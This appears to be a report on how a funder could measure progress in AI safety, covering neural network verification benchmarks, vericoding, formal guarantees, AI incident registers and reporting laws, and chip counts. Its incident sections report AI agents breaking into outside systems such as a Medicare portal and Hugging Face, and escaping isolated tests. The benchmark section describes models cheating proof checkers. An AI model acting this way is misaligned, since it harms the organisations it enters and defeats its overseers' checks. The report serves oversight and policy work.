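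The chatbot questions also show how little a specification may cover. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a tiny network then sorts the lists into two classes, for instance to recognise when a user is asking whether the chatbot is a robot. The proof covers only the tiny network. It guarantees the right class for every list whose numbers fall within set ranges, but a new way of asking the question may produce a list outside them. In another set, the property is that a robot's vision system can withstand camera movements, which include shifts of a hundredth of a millimetre.

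### How far the networks are from frontier models

VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, was added to the competition in 2022 and was still its largest network four years later, though researchers may have verified larger ones elsewhere. The winner proved all 18 of the network's properties, which cover changes ranging from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. A leading model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times larger than VGGNet-16.

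That comparison understates the gap, because VGGNet-16 has a simple design from 2014, while large language models are transformers, which are much harder to verify. The competition's set of vision transformers contains two networks, the larger with 76,000 parameters. Their designers cut them to two or three layers to make verification possible, and the networks label only about 60 percent of images correctly. A trillion-parameter model is about 13 million times bigger than the larger network. A set of image generators with up to 68 million parameters also includes transformers, but those networks take only five numbers as input. Size is only part of the difficulty, since nobody has written down a property of a chatbot's answers that would be worth proving, as "the label does not change" is for a photograph.

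The range of applications has grown faster than the size of the networks. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) observed that most work concerned small changes to images, and doubted whether this work would extend to problems such as malware detection. In 2026 the winning tool solved all 150 questions in a malware set. The aircraft questions once took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per question.

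Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this lowers its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, one such network in the competition labels 83.5 percent of test images correctly. A verifier can prove that for 66.0 percent of test images, the label is correct and stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 2/255 of the full brightness range. At 8/255, which is still barely visible, two similar networks label fewer than 58 percent correctly and have proofs for about 35 percent. The proven share, called certified accuracy, would make a better coverage target than the share of questions solved, because it counts only the network's successes and is measured as a share of the test images.

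### Verdicts without proofs

The competition's verdicts are not yet backed by machine-checked proofs. The organisers can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but they have to accept a tool's claim that a property holds unless another tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs for such claims as a longer-term goal.

The gap matters because verifiers have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. A new, unfinished tool accounted for 955 of these errors, but the fourth-place tool had 94. The winning tool had one error, in a set that contains deliberately hidden counterexamples.

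In the transformer set, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while the winner could establish only 123. ACT may have found a better method, or it may answer "holds" too readily. It gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and the transformer set is unlikely to expose this fault because its designers filtered out cases with known counterexamples. Without a proof, nobody can tell which explanation is right. A funder could reasonably pay to have tools produce proofs, so that outsiders can check their answers.

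Outsiders also have little say over which questions are used for scoring. Entrants propose many of the questions, and a set of questions enters the main track if at least half of the entrants vote for it. The winning team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 sets. There is no sign that this was improper, and one of the sets the team contributed revealed the team's own error. But a funder committing money for decades would need someone without a tool in the contest to choose the questions.

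### Software that AI writes with a proof

For ordinary software, the equivalent of the competition is a benchmark in which an AI model receives a formal specification and has to write a program and a proof that the program meets it. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) call this vericoding, as opposed to "vibe coding", in which an AI writes a program from a description in ordinary language, with no guarantee that it is correct. They collected 12,504 specifications in three languages: Dafny, Verus (which works on Rust programs) and Lean (which mathematicians also use). In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver fills in much of the proof, while in Lean, whoever writes the proof has to direct it in more detail.

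Nine AI models attempted the tasks in 2025. Each usually had five tries, and received the checker's error messages after each failure.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Verus | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% |

The scores in the right-hand column are the ones most people quote, but they describe no system that anyone could use, because they combine the successes of nine models. (The Lean row leaves out about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications.)

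The collection includes two earlier Lean benchmarks, VERINA with 189 tasks and CLEVER with 161. In their original form, both also require the model to write the specification from a plain-language description. Bursuc and colleagues supplied the specification and tested only the program and proof. At least one model solved 25 percent of the VERINA tasks and 8 percent of the CLEVER tasks. When they translated 157 of the VERINA tasks into Dafny, the VERINA figure rose to 87 percent. The choice of language therefore affects the score far more than most differences between models do, although some translations were also easier than the originals.

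These results are out of date. The best models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which their developers have since replaced more than once. Researchers have also moved towards larger tasks than those of 2025, which typically needed fewer than 100 lines of code. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a thesis from May 2026, uses the vericoding benchmark for breadth but adds Dalek Bench, in which a model completes and repairs Lean proofs inside an existing code repository. Before setting a target on any of these benchmarks, a funder should pay for a fresh run with current models, because the 2025 scores are probably far below what those models would achieve.

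### When AI meets the target early

DafnyBench, an older benchmark, gives some idea of the pace of progress. It supplies 782 existing programs, and the model only has to add the hints that the solver needs. The best model solved 68 percent in June 2024, and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89 percent by the time of the 2025 study. Bursuc and colleagues describe a rise from 68 to 96 percent, but the higher figure again combines the results of several models.

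On the like-for-like figures, the unsolved share fell by two-thirds in about 15 months, from 32 to 11 percent. If the unsolved share in Lean fell at the same rate, the best single model's score would rise from 18 percent to above 90 percent in early 2028. This projection is crude. It may be too fast, because writing a program and a Lean proof is harder than adding hints, but it could as easily be too slow, given what happened to FrontierMath. A milestone of "90 percent on the vericoding benchmark by 2035" would probably be out of date long before the funding ended.

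Paying for higher scores on verification benchmarks would be a poor use of safety money. AI companies already want their models to write correct code, so scores are likely to rise as models become more capable, whether or not a foundation pays. But they may not pay for proofs about software that earns nobody any money, such as the free code libraries that banks and hospitals depend on.

That proofs are becoming easier to produce still helps long-term funders, because they can measure progress by the share of software in use that is verified instead of the share of benchmark tasks solved. A foundation could publish a list of critical components and track how many have a checked proof of some agreed property. That share would start close to zero because, as Bursuc and colleagues note, programmers apply formal verification to only a tiny fraction of software. Reaching 90 percent would also require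 maintainers to adopt the verified versions, which is slower than improving a model. Coverage would lapse whenever someone changed the code, but an AI that can write the proof once should usually be able to repair it easily.

### How a weak specification defeats the test

One task in the vericoding benchmark asks for a program that adds two binary numbers, each stored as a list of zeros and ones. The specification has two conditions:

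1. Every item in the result is a zero or a one.
2. The value of the result equals the sum of the two inputs.

Suppose the author forgets the second condition. A program that always returns an empty list now meets the specification, because an empty list contains nothing other than zeros and ones. The proof is valid, so the checker accepts it and the benchmark records a success, even though the program is useless.

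Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful solutions from each source in each language. About 9 percent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 percent had poor translations, so roughly a quarter of those inspected proved something other than what the original author intended. If the same share held for all the Verus tasks, the combined score of 44 percent would mean that about 34 percent of programs had a proof of what was intended.

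The researchers also had to block outright cheating. A model can write a command that makes the checker assume whatever the proof needs, or it can replace the required result with the word "true". Software can detect these tricks. Detecting a weak specification is harder because somebody has to know what the program was for. An AI can help by looking for obviously wrong programs that still meet the specification, but it cannot determine what the users want.

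The same weakness would be more serious in a safety target. If a funder pays for each component with a proof, the easiest way to earn the money is to prove something trivial about every component, such as that it always returns a number. Coverage could reach 100 percent within months. The funder would have to specify in advance which property must be proved and pay an independent group to look for flaws in the specifications.

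### The Great Refactor

Choosing a single property that is easy to state and worth having everywhere avoids most of this problem. Memory safety is the obvious candidate. Programs in older languages such as C can read or overwrite memory they should not touch, and attackers exploit these mistakes to take control of machines. Rust's compiler prevents most of these mistakes by rejecting code that breaks certain rules, so compiling a Rust program is a limited form of machine-checked proof.

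The Great Refactor is a proposal to use AI to translate roughly 100 million lines of old open-source code into Rust by 2030, for around $100 million. It belongs to The Launch Sequence, a collection of projects from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. In the collection's foreword, *Preparing for Launch*, Fist, Burga and Hwang argue that the order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as which ones arrive. AI that finds security holes can help attackers or defenders, and nothing guarantees that defensive tools will keep pace. Secure code is more useful if it is written before attackers have powerful AI.

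Outsiders could check much of this goal. The code would be public, and anyone could count the lines and run the compiler. The count would still need rules:

- Rust lets programmers mark sections as "unsafe", which switches off some of the checks. A hasty translation could mark nearly everything this way, so only lines outside such sections should count.
- The new program must do what the old one did. Tests can provide some evidence of this, and a proof of equivalence would provide much more.
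- A translation that nobody installs protects nobody. The better measure is the share of running systems that use the new version, which is harder to observe.

A target measured in lines of code also gives translators a reason to start with long, easy and unimportant programs. To measure coverage, the target would need a published list of critical libraries as its denominator. The project would make AI-assisted hacking harder, but it would not stop an AI system from causing harm through means it has permission to use.

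### The argument for Guaranteed Safe AI

Supporters of a more ambitious approach, called Guaranteed Safe AI, want to prove that AI systems will not cause harm in the world. David Dalrymple, who set up a programme on it at ARIA, explains the case in *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a statement of the programme's aims. Developers currently test a model on a finite set of questions or ask skilled people to provoke it. These tests can reveal problems, but when they find none, users may still discover one by prompting the model, or connecting it to other software, in a way that nobody tried.

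Dalrymple would prefer a guarantee of this form:

for every starting condition C in a family I, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most p.

The family can be infinite, so no test could cover it, but a proof might. The guarantee needs a mathematical model of the part of the world in which the AI acts, a specification of what counts as harm in that model, and a proof that the AI meets the specification. Checking the proof is easy, even though finding it may be extremely difficult, so people could ask a powerful AI they do not trust to produce it and rely only on a small checker. Dalrymple calls this arrangement a gatekeeper because it would allow an AI to act only within limits that people had agreed on.

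Sceptics reply that the specification and the model of the world are harder to get right than the proof. As the binary-number example showed, people can get even a two-line arithmetic specification wrong. "Do not harm anyone" is far harder to specify, and a useful proof would also need a model of how patients, markets or voters respond to what the AI does. No adequate model exists for many of the worst dangers, such as a new pathogen or the gradual manipulation of public opinion.

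A simple sum shows the force of this objection. Let p be the proved limit on the probability of harm if the model of the world is accurate, and let q be the probability that the model is wrong in some way that matters. Then

probability of harm ≤ p + q.

A proof might reduce the chance of failure within the model to one in a million. But if there is a one percent chance that the model omits something important, the guaranteed limit on real-world risk is still only about one in a hundred, and more work on the proof cannot improve it. The chance of such an omission, unlike the chance of failure within the model, is a matter of judgement.

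To address this, Dalrymple would have teams of people audit the models, and he wants AI assistants to help experts build them, since nobody could write out all the necessary detail by hand. He would also begin with systems such as electricity grids, which engineers have modelled for decades and where q may be quite small. The disagreement is about whether success there would carry over to other systems. A grid controller that stays within its limits is valuable, but people fear advanced AI mainly because it could act in places that no one thought to model. If most AI systems run without a gatekeeper, the guarantee also does not cover them. Dalrymple hopes that safeguarded systems would help defend society against the rest.

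Sceptics of formal guarantees have the stronger argument about general-purpose AI, at least until someone builds a trustworthy model of a messy human setting. The case for guarantees in narrow control systems is strong even if the sceptics are right about general-purpose AI.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA gave the programme £59 million. The 2024 plan has three technical areas, each meant to answer a common objection.

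**Scaffolding** is a response to the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. The researchers would build a language for models and specifications, a proof checker, and tools that experts without mathematical training could use.

The goal in **machine learning** is to build a controller for a complex and important system, prove limits on the controller's failures, and show in simulation that it still outperforms controllers without proven limits. Achieving this would counter the claim that a provable system could not compete.

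**Applications** answers the claim that nobody would use such a system. The goal is for an organisation to keep one in actual service.

By the end of the programme, ARIA wanted to show a system that beats existing practice in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple lists grid balancing, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks as candidates. He also hoped to persuade the world's researchers that this route could make superhuman AI safe in under 15 years, while delivering more than 5 percent of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

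In the second version of its plan, ARIA brought forward the first call for applications so that real users would shape the theory sooner, merged the machine-learning work into one large award, and widened the definition of a guarantee. The first version required proved limits. The second also accepts estimates that are certain to be correct only in the long run, provided that their developers train them against deliberate attempts to mislead them. This may be sensible, since strict limits could prove unattainable, but it weakens the programme's main attraction for an outsider, because these estimates have no fixed margin of error when someone uses them.

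Outsiders could check whether a controller is in service and compare its record with that of the system it replaced. They could also rerun the proof checker if ARIA published the proofs, although under the plan much of the machine-learning research is expected to stay private by default. The value of full deployment could only be estimated, and there is no test for the hoped-for consensus among researchers. A funder copying the programme could tie staged payments to the first two checks and treat the rest as aspirations.

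### The five tests

| Target | Defined denominator | Outside check | Cost of next step | Survives new technology | Reduces harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNN-COMP questions solved | Yes, but entrants help to choose it | Partly, until tools supply proofs | Unknown | Poorly, as transformers show | Hardly |
| Vericoding score | Yes | Yes | Low and falling | Likely to fill up within a few years | Only indirectly |
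| Share of critical software that is memory-safe or proved | Only if someone publishes a list | Yes | Easy to estimate from a pilot | Fairly well | Yes, mainly against hacking |
| A safeguarded controller in service | None, because it is a single milestone | Partly | Unknown | Possibly | Yes, within its own field |

Critical software is the strongest candidate for long-term funding. A board could start with a list of a few hundred libraries, pay for a pilot to learn the cost per component, and publicly revise the list as software changes. Most of the early money would go to AI systems that translate code and write proofs. As that work gets cheaper, the budget should shift towards people who write specifications, look for flaws in them, and persuade maintainers to adopt the results. Their work depends on knowing what the software is for, and there is little reason to expect its cost to fall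 as quickly.

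## Incident registers and how complete they are

An incident register is a list of events in which AI caused harm or came close to it. It can include failures that nobody foresaw, whereas a proof rules out only the failures that somebody thought to specify. A register's completeness is the share of all incidents that it records. Nobody knows how many incidents have occurred, but there is a standard way to estimate the total from two separate lists. The number of recorded incidents is a poor target by itself, because it rises both when AI does more harm and when people report more incidents.

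### What counts as an incident

If a self-driving car hits a cyclist, that is an incident. If it brakes late and just misses her, that is a near miss. If its software cannot recognise cyclists in heavy rain but the car has not yet encountered one in those conditions, that is a hazard.

The two best-known public registers classify these cases differently. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives both definitions. The AI Incident Database (AIID) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involves an AI system, so the near miss counts. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, counts an event as an incident only if harm actually occurred. It classes anything that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" as a hazard, which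 would include both the near miss and the fault in the rain. Users can view incidents, hazards or both, so the total depends on their choice.

The OECD's list of harms is also broad. It covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, harm to property, communities or the environment, and violations of rights, including intellectual property rights (as quoted by beSpacific, a research blog). A copyright dispute can therefore count as much toward the total as a death. Experts and officials spent more than 18 months deliberating over these definitions, according to the OECD's account, *Name it to tame it*. People can still disagree about what is "plausible", and a careful editor could find an almost unlimited number of hazards.

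Even with a fixed definition, someone has to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) used DSEwiki, a German website for software developers, as a noticeboard. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. Outside investigators counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). A register could reasonably record this as one incident or as thousands.

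### Estimating completeness from two lists

Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate the number of animals in a population when they cannot see them all. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) gives the example of a biologist who catches seven fish, marks them and puts them back. When she makes a second catch, 40 percent of the fish in it are marked. Her first catch was therefore probably about 40 percent of all the fish, which suggests a total of about 17.

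The same reasoning works for incidents. Suppose one register lists 200 AI incidents, another lists 150, and 60 appear on both. The first register contains 60 of the second one's 150, or 40 percent. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 200 incidents are 40 percent of the total:

estimated total = 200 × 150 / 60 = 500.

Together the two registers hold 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different incidents, or 58 percent of the estimated total of 500. Allowing only for chance, a standard 95 percent range for the total is about 420 to 580, which puts completeness between 50 and 69 percent.

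The estimate assumes that an incident on one register is no more likely than any other to appear on the second. AI registers violate this assumption because, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, both the AIID and the OECD monitor take their incidents from news articles. Both therefore tend to include the same well-publicized incidents and miss the same obscure ones. This inflates the overlap, which makes the estimated total too low and the estimated completeness too high.

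Errors in matching records have the opposite effect. If editors miss that two entries describe the same event, the overlap looks too small. This is a real risk, because *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared the AIID with another public register, AIAAIC, and found only six compatible data fields. The AIID had no country field, for example. The table shows how much each error could matter for two registers of 200 and 150 incidents.

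| Situation | Found on both lists | Estimated total | Apparently different incidents | Estimated completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent lists, correctly matched | 60 | 500 | 290 | 58% |
| Both lists favour the same big stories | 100 | 300 | 250 | 83% |
| Editors miss 20 of the 60 matches | 40 | 750 | 310 | 41% |

The two registers in the second row hold fewer different incidents than those in the first, but they appear far more complete because their editors read the same newspapers. A funder who paid for a high completeness score would therefore be rewarding overlap between sources.

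Methods such as those in *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) can correct for bad matching, but they cannot account for incidents that no journalist wrote about. Even if two lists sampled the news at random, comparing them would only estimate how many incidents had made the news. If that number were 500 and another 500 had never made the news, the registers' real completeness would be 29 percent. No published study appears to have used capture-recapture on AI incidents, and an estimate from the existing public databases would probably mislead more than it helped.

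A better second list would come from a random sample of what AI systems actually did. An auditor could read randomly chosen agent runs from a company's logs and check whether each reportable incident they found was in the register. If the sample contained 50 incidents and 20 of them were in the register, the register would cover about 40 percent of the incidents in that company's logs. Because the sample is random, this estimate works even if some kinds of incident are more likely to be registered than others. But incidents may be rare. If one run in a million contained a reportable incident, the auditor would need about 50 million runs to find 50. Only an automated search could get through that many, and it would miss some incidents. The method also can't count harm from models that people run on their own machines.

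### Three laws that require reports

The European Union, California and New York each have a law that requires developers of the most powerful models to report some incidents.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Trigger | A "serious incident" involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | A "critical safety incident" | A "critical safety incident" |
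| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The European Commission's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A state office |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The definition of a reportable incident affects a register's completeness more than the reporting deadline does. In California, critical safety incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights, a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). In July 2026, during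 an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said that this did not meet its threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). OpenAI called the episode its most severe of the kind, so a law that leaves it out covers very few incidents.

The European duty is probably wider, but it is vaguer. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face case was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about that case. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company filed no formal report on a separate incident known as "RubyGems". The article notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious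 an incident has to be to be reportable.

The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days run from the date the developer discovers the incident, according to the text of the statute on CounselStack, a legal database. New York's 72 hours run from when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York's rule may therefore be less strict than it sounds, because a company could spend weeks deciding whether an event qualifies. Under either rule, the deadline period never begins for a company that does not look for incidents. OpenAI has asked California to close part of this gap by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could break through a third party's security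 and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

Outsiders will see little of what companies report. Californians cannot obtain the reports through public records requests, and copies sent to legislators and the governor may have trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). The Office of Emergency Services must also send the legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, and the official listing by California Agency Reports gives no end date. These reports could become a useful long series, but the first may contain very few incidents, given what the state said about Hugging Face, and a low number would not mean that little had happened. The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki case but declined to say when, so outsiders cannot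 tell whether it was late.

New York's system will take incident reports from the public as well as from developers. Each report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. The EU's public complaints tool excludes breaches by developers of general-purpose models. Employees of those developers can use a separate anonymous channel, and companies that build on the models have their own, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

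### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show how long disclosure takes and who makes it. The table gives the delay from the start of each incident to the day the public first heard of it.

| Incident | When it happened | Who made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | 5 days |
| OpenAI agents on DSEwiki | 11 May–2 July | Outside researchers, 4 September | 116 days |
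| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | Australia's prime minister, 24 September | 97 days |
| Claude models at three organisations | From April | Anthropic, 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Six smaller OpenAI incidents | From October 2025 | OpenAI, 16 September | About 11 months for the earliest |

The delay was shortest in the case where the victim noticed the attack. Hugging Face announced it before anyone had publicly linked it to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's own investigation, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, four days after the announcement. A small company or a public agency with weaker security might never have noticed the attack.

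The Australian case has the best public record, because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the timeline. An OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending gained access to the portal on 19 June in Australia, which was still 18 June in California. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. That was 83 days after the access. (Some counts give 84, but they start from the American date and end on the Australian one.)

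OpenAI took at most 54 of those days to find the incident, then at least 29 to tell the agency. If California's 15-day limit had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the incident by 27 August. OpenAI sent its email to an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September, and Anthony Albanese told reporters about it in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia).

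The government also had reasons for delay. On 18 September the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A register should therefore list separately when the developer told the victim and when the public heard. Albanese complained about how long OpenAI had taken, but he also said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

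In the wiki case, four researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that, a day after they published, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. OpenAI promised a disclosure policy, which it published on 16 September together with the six smaller incidents.

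The policy sets deadlines that no law yet sets. OpenAI will publish cases that are ready within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). It took much longer to publish several of the six incidents. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives their discovery dates as 25 May, 9 July and 9 August, so OpenAI published them 114, 69 and 38 days after discovery. But the new deadlines generally do not apply to complex cases that involve third parties, which go on a slower track. Outsiders most need a deadline for those cases, and the Medicare breach would probably have been one.

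Anthropic disclosed its incidents itself, as OpenAI did in its six reports, but it did so late. The company announced on 30 July that three Claude models had broken into real organisations during security tests that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) dates the earliest of these tests to April. Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. That newspaper's list does not include Google, which could mean that Google's agents caused no such incidents, that the company did not find them, or that it did not publish them.

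### Why better reporting raises the count

OpenAI has the longest list of known incidents partly because it searched billions of old runs and published some of what it found. Its policy also covers more than the laws do, since an incident need not have harmed anyone or be part of a pattern, as Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026) explains. A funder who ranked companies by their number of public incidents would put OpenAI last and favor companies that never searched for incidents.

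The number of recorded incidents equals the number that occur multiplied by the register's completeness. For example, if 500 incidents occur in the first year and the register includes 20 percent of them, it records 100. If safety has improved five years later and only 300 occur, but the register now includes 60 percent of them, it records 180. Recorded incidents have then risen by 80 percent even though actual incidents have fallen by 40 percent.

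Hospitals have long had incomplete error records too. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared medication errors in eight hospital units. She expected the best-led teams to have the fewest, but they had the highest recorded rates. An observer who did not know the figures found that nurses in the high-rate units talked about mistakes more openly. The most likely explanation is that the better teams reported more of their mistakes rather than making more. The sample was small and Edmondson could not measure unrecorded errors, so the study shows that high counts can accompany good management but not how often they do.

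NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake receive some protection from penalties. Reports have grown from a few hundred a month to several thousand, while fatal airline accidents have become much rarer, so a rising count is compatible with falling danger. Part of the growth in reports comes from heavier traffic and easier filing. These trends don't prove that the reports made flying safer, because aircraft and training also improved.

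People in aviation can interpret the number of incident reports by comparing it with the accident rate. That rate is close to complete, whatever pilots choose to report, because an airliner cannot crash without anyone noticing. AI has no equivalent measure, because an agent that copies a file from a poorly guarded server may leave a trace only in its developer's logs. OpenAI has said that its six reports do not indicate how often such behaviour occurs, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

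The design of a reporting system affects how many people use it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine systems in safety-critical industries to draw lessons for the United States, and discusses near misses, mandatory thresholds, voluntary channels and reporter anonymity. A law with penalties suits severe incidents that a regulator might discover anyway. Reporting of near misses depends much more on goodwill, and anyone who ties money to a low number of near misses will soon receive fewer reports and learn less.

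### Measures a funder could use

Time to report is the most practical measure, because a funder can calculate it without knowing how many incidents occurred. It should have three parts: the time from the incident to its discovery, from discovery to notifying the victim or regulator, and from discovery to publication. The first shows how well a company monitors its systems, and the other two show how quickly it tells people. Recording all three also makes it harder for a company to hide a delay by claiming it discovered the incident late.

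Even when a company publishes an incident's dates, the date it was found can be mistaken for the date it happened. News reports placed one of OpenAI's file uploads in May 2026, when the company found it, although it had happened months earlier. The average delay before incidents come to light will also look too short if it is measured too soon. At the end of 2027, the only known incidents from that year will be those that surfaced quickly. A fair comparison would give every year's incidents the same time to surface, for example by measuring the delay for 2027 incidents at the end of 2029.

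The share of incidents that the developer disclosed first is harder to interpret. In the table of 2026 cases, developers were the first to disclose OpenAI's six smaller incidents and Anthropic's three break-ins, but not the Hugging Face, wiki and Medicare cases. The share is nine out of 12, or 75 percent, if each incident is counted separately, but two out of five, or 40 percent, if each row of the table counts as one case. A company could also raise its share by publishing dozens of trivial incidents while withholding a serious one. The measure would be more useful if it covered only incidents that affected someone outside the company, and if an outside body decided how to count them.

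Measuring the overlap between lists should come third, after somebody has built two lists that do not draw on the same news coverage. The best pair would be a company's own register and a random sample of its logs. The next best pair would be reports from developers and reports from the organisations whose systems the agents entered, though large incidents would still be more likely to appear on both.

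A milestone for 2030 might cover only cases in which an AI agent entered an outside organisation's computers without permission. It could require developers to tell the victim within three days of discovery in 90 percent of known cases. It could also require the register to include at least 80 percent of all such cases, as estimated from an independent sample of logs. If the sample contained 60 incidents and the register listed 48 of them, the estimate would be 80 percent, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 70 to 90 percent. A board that wanted to be confident that the true figure was above 80 percent would need a larger sample or a higher estimate.

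Such a target does fairly well on the five tests. Its denominator is an estimate, which a narrow definition makes possible, whereas "all AI incidents" has no stable total. Outsiders can check the time to report wherever both dates are public, as they did in Australia, but they cannot check completeness without access to logs, which no company currently has to give them for this purpose. The cost of keeping a register is modest and easy to predict. Nobody knows what it would cost to raise completeness from 60 to 70 percent, because that depends on how many runs someone must search to find one incident. A pilot with a single company could provide a first estimate.

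The target should remain useful through changes in technology better than most, because a break-in can be counted whatever kind of system commits it. The tools for searching the logs would need regular replacement. The Medicare case also shows how faster reporting can reduce harm. The portal stayed online for 88 days after the agent got in, when anyone else could have found the same weakness. If OpenAI had told the agency on 12 August and staff had reacted as quickly as they later did, the portal would have gone offline about four weeks earlier. A register cannot prevent the first incident of a new kind, and it would be of little use if that incident were the catastrophe. A funder could start measuring reporting times in 2027, but should not promise a level of completeness until someone has tried the log sample.

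## Physical counts of chips, data centres and training runs

Computing power, or compute, is the easiest part of AI to count. Advanced AI chips are physical objects that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a handful of companies design nearly all of them. An AI incident, by contrast, may leave no trace outside a developer's logs. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a small city, so they need cooling equipment and substations that are visible in satellite photographs. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks and leaves bills and logs. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues add that governments can keep chips from a buyer, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm can make another.

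Most counts are in H100-equivalents. One unit is the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 units.

### Counting chips from sales

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* presents what the group believes is the most complete public estimate of the world's stock of AI chips. At release, the total was above 15 million H100-equivalents. Chip companies rarely publish exact sales, so Epoch AI bases its estimates for Nvidia and AMD on their reported revenue, which it divides among their products. The result depends heavily on chip prices, which are often secret. Revenue of $30 billion means a million chips at $30,000 each, but only 750,000 at $40,000. The estimate covers the main chips of six designers and leaves out smaller ones.

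Bookkeeping errors can also distort these counts. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice in a companion estimate of chip ownership, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent.

Epoch AI uses customs records to track where chips end up, because sales figures don't show this. Its *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. Customs records are only as accurate as what traders declare. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

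### Finding data centres and estimating what is inside

Epoch's analysts learn of new sites from company announcements, news reports, social media posts, other databases and their own earlier work. They then buy satellite images and look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. The size and number of the cooling fans indicate how much heat the building can remove, and therefore how much power its computers use. Epoch AI then estimates the number of chips:

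chips = power of the computing equipment / (power per chip × 1.74)

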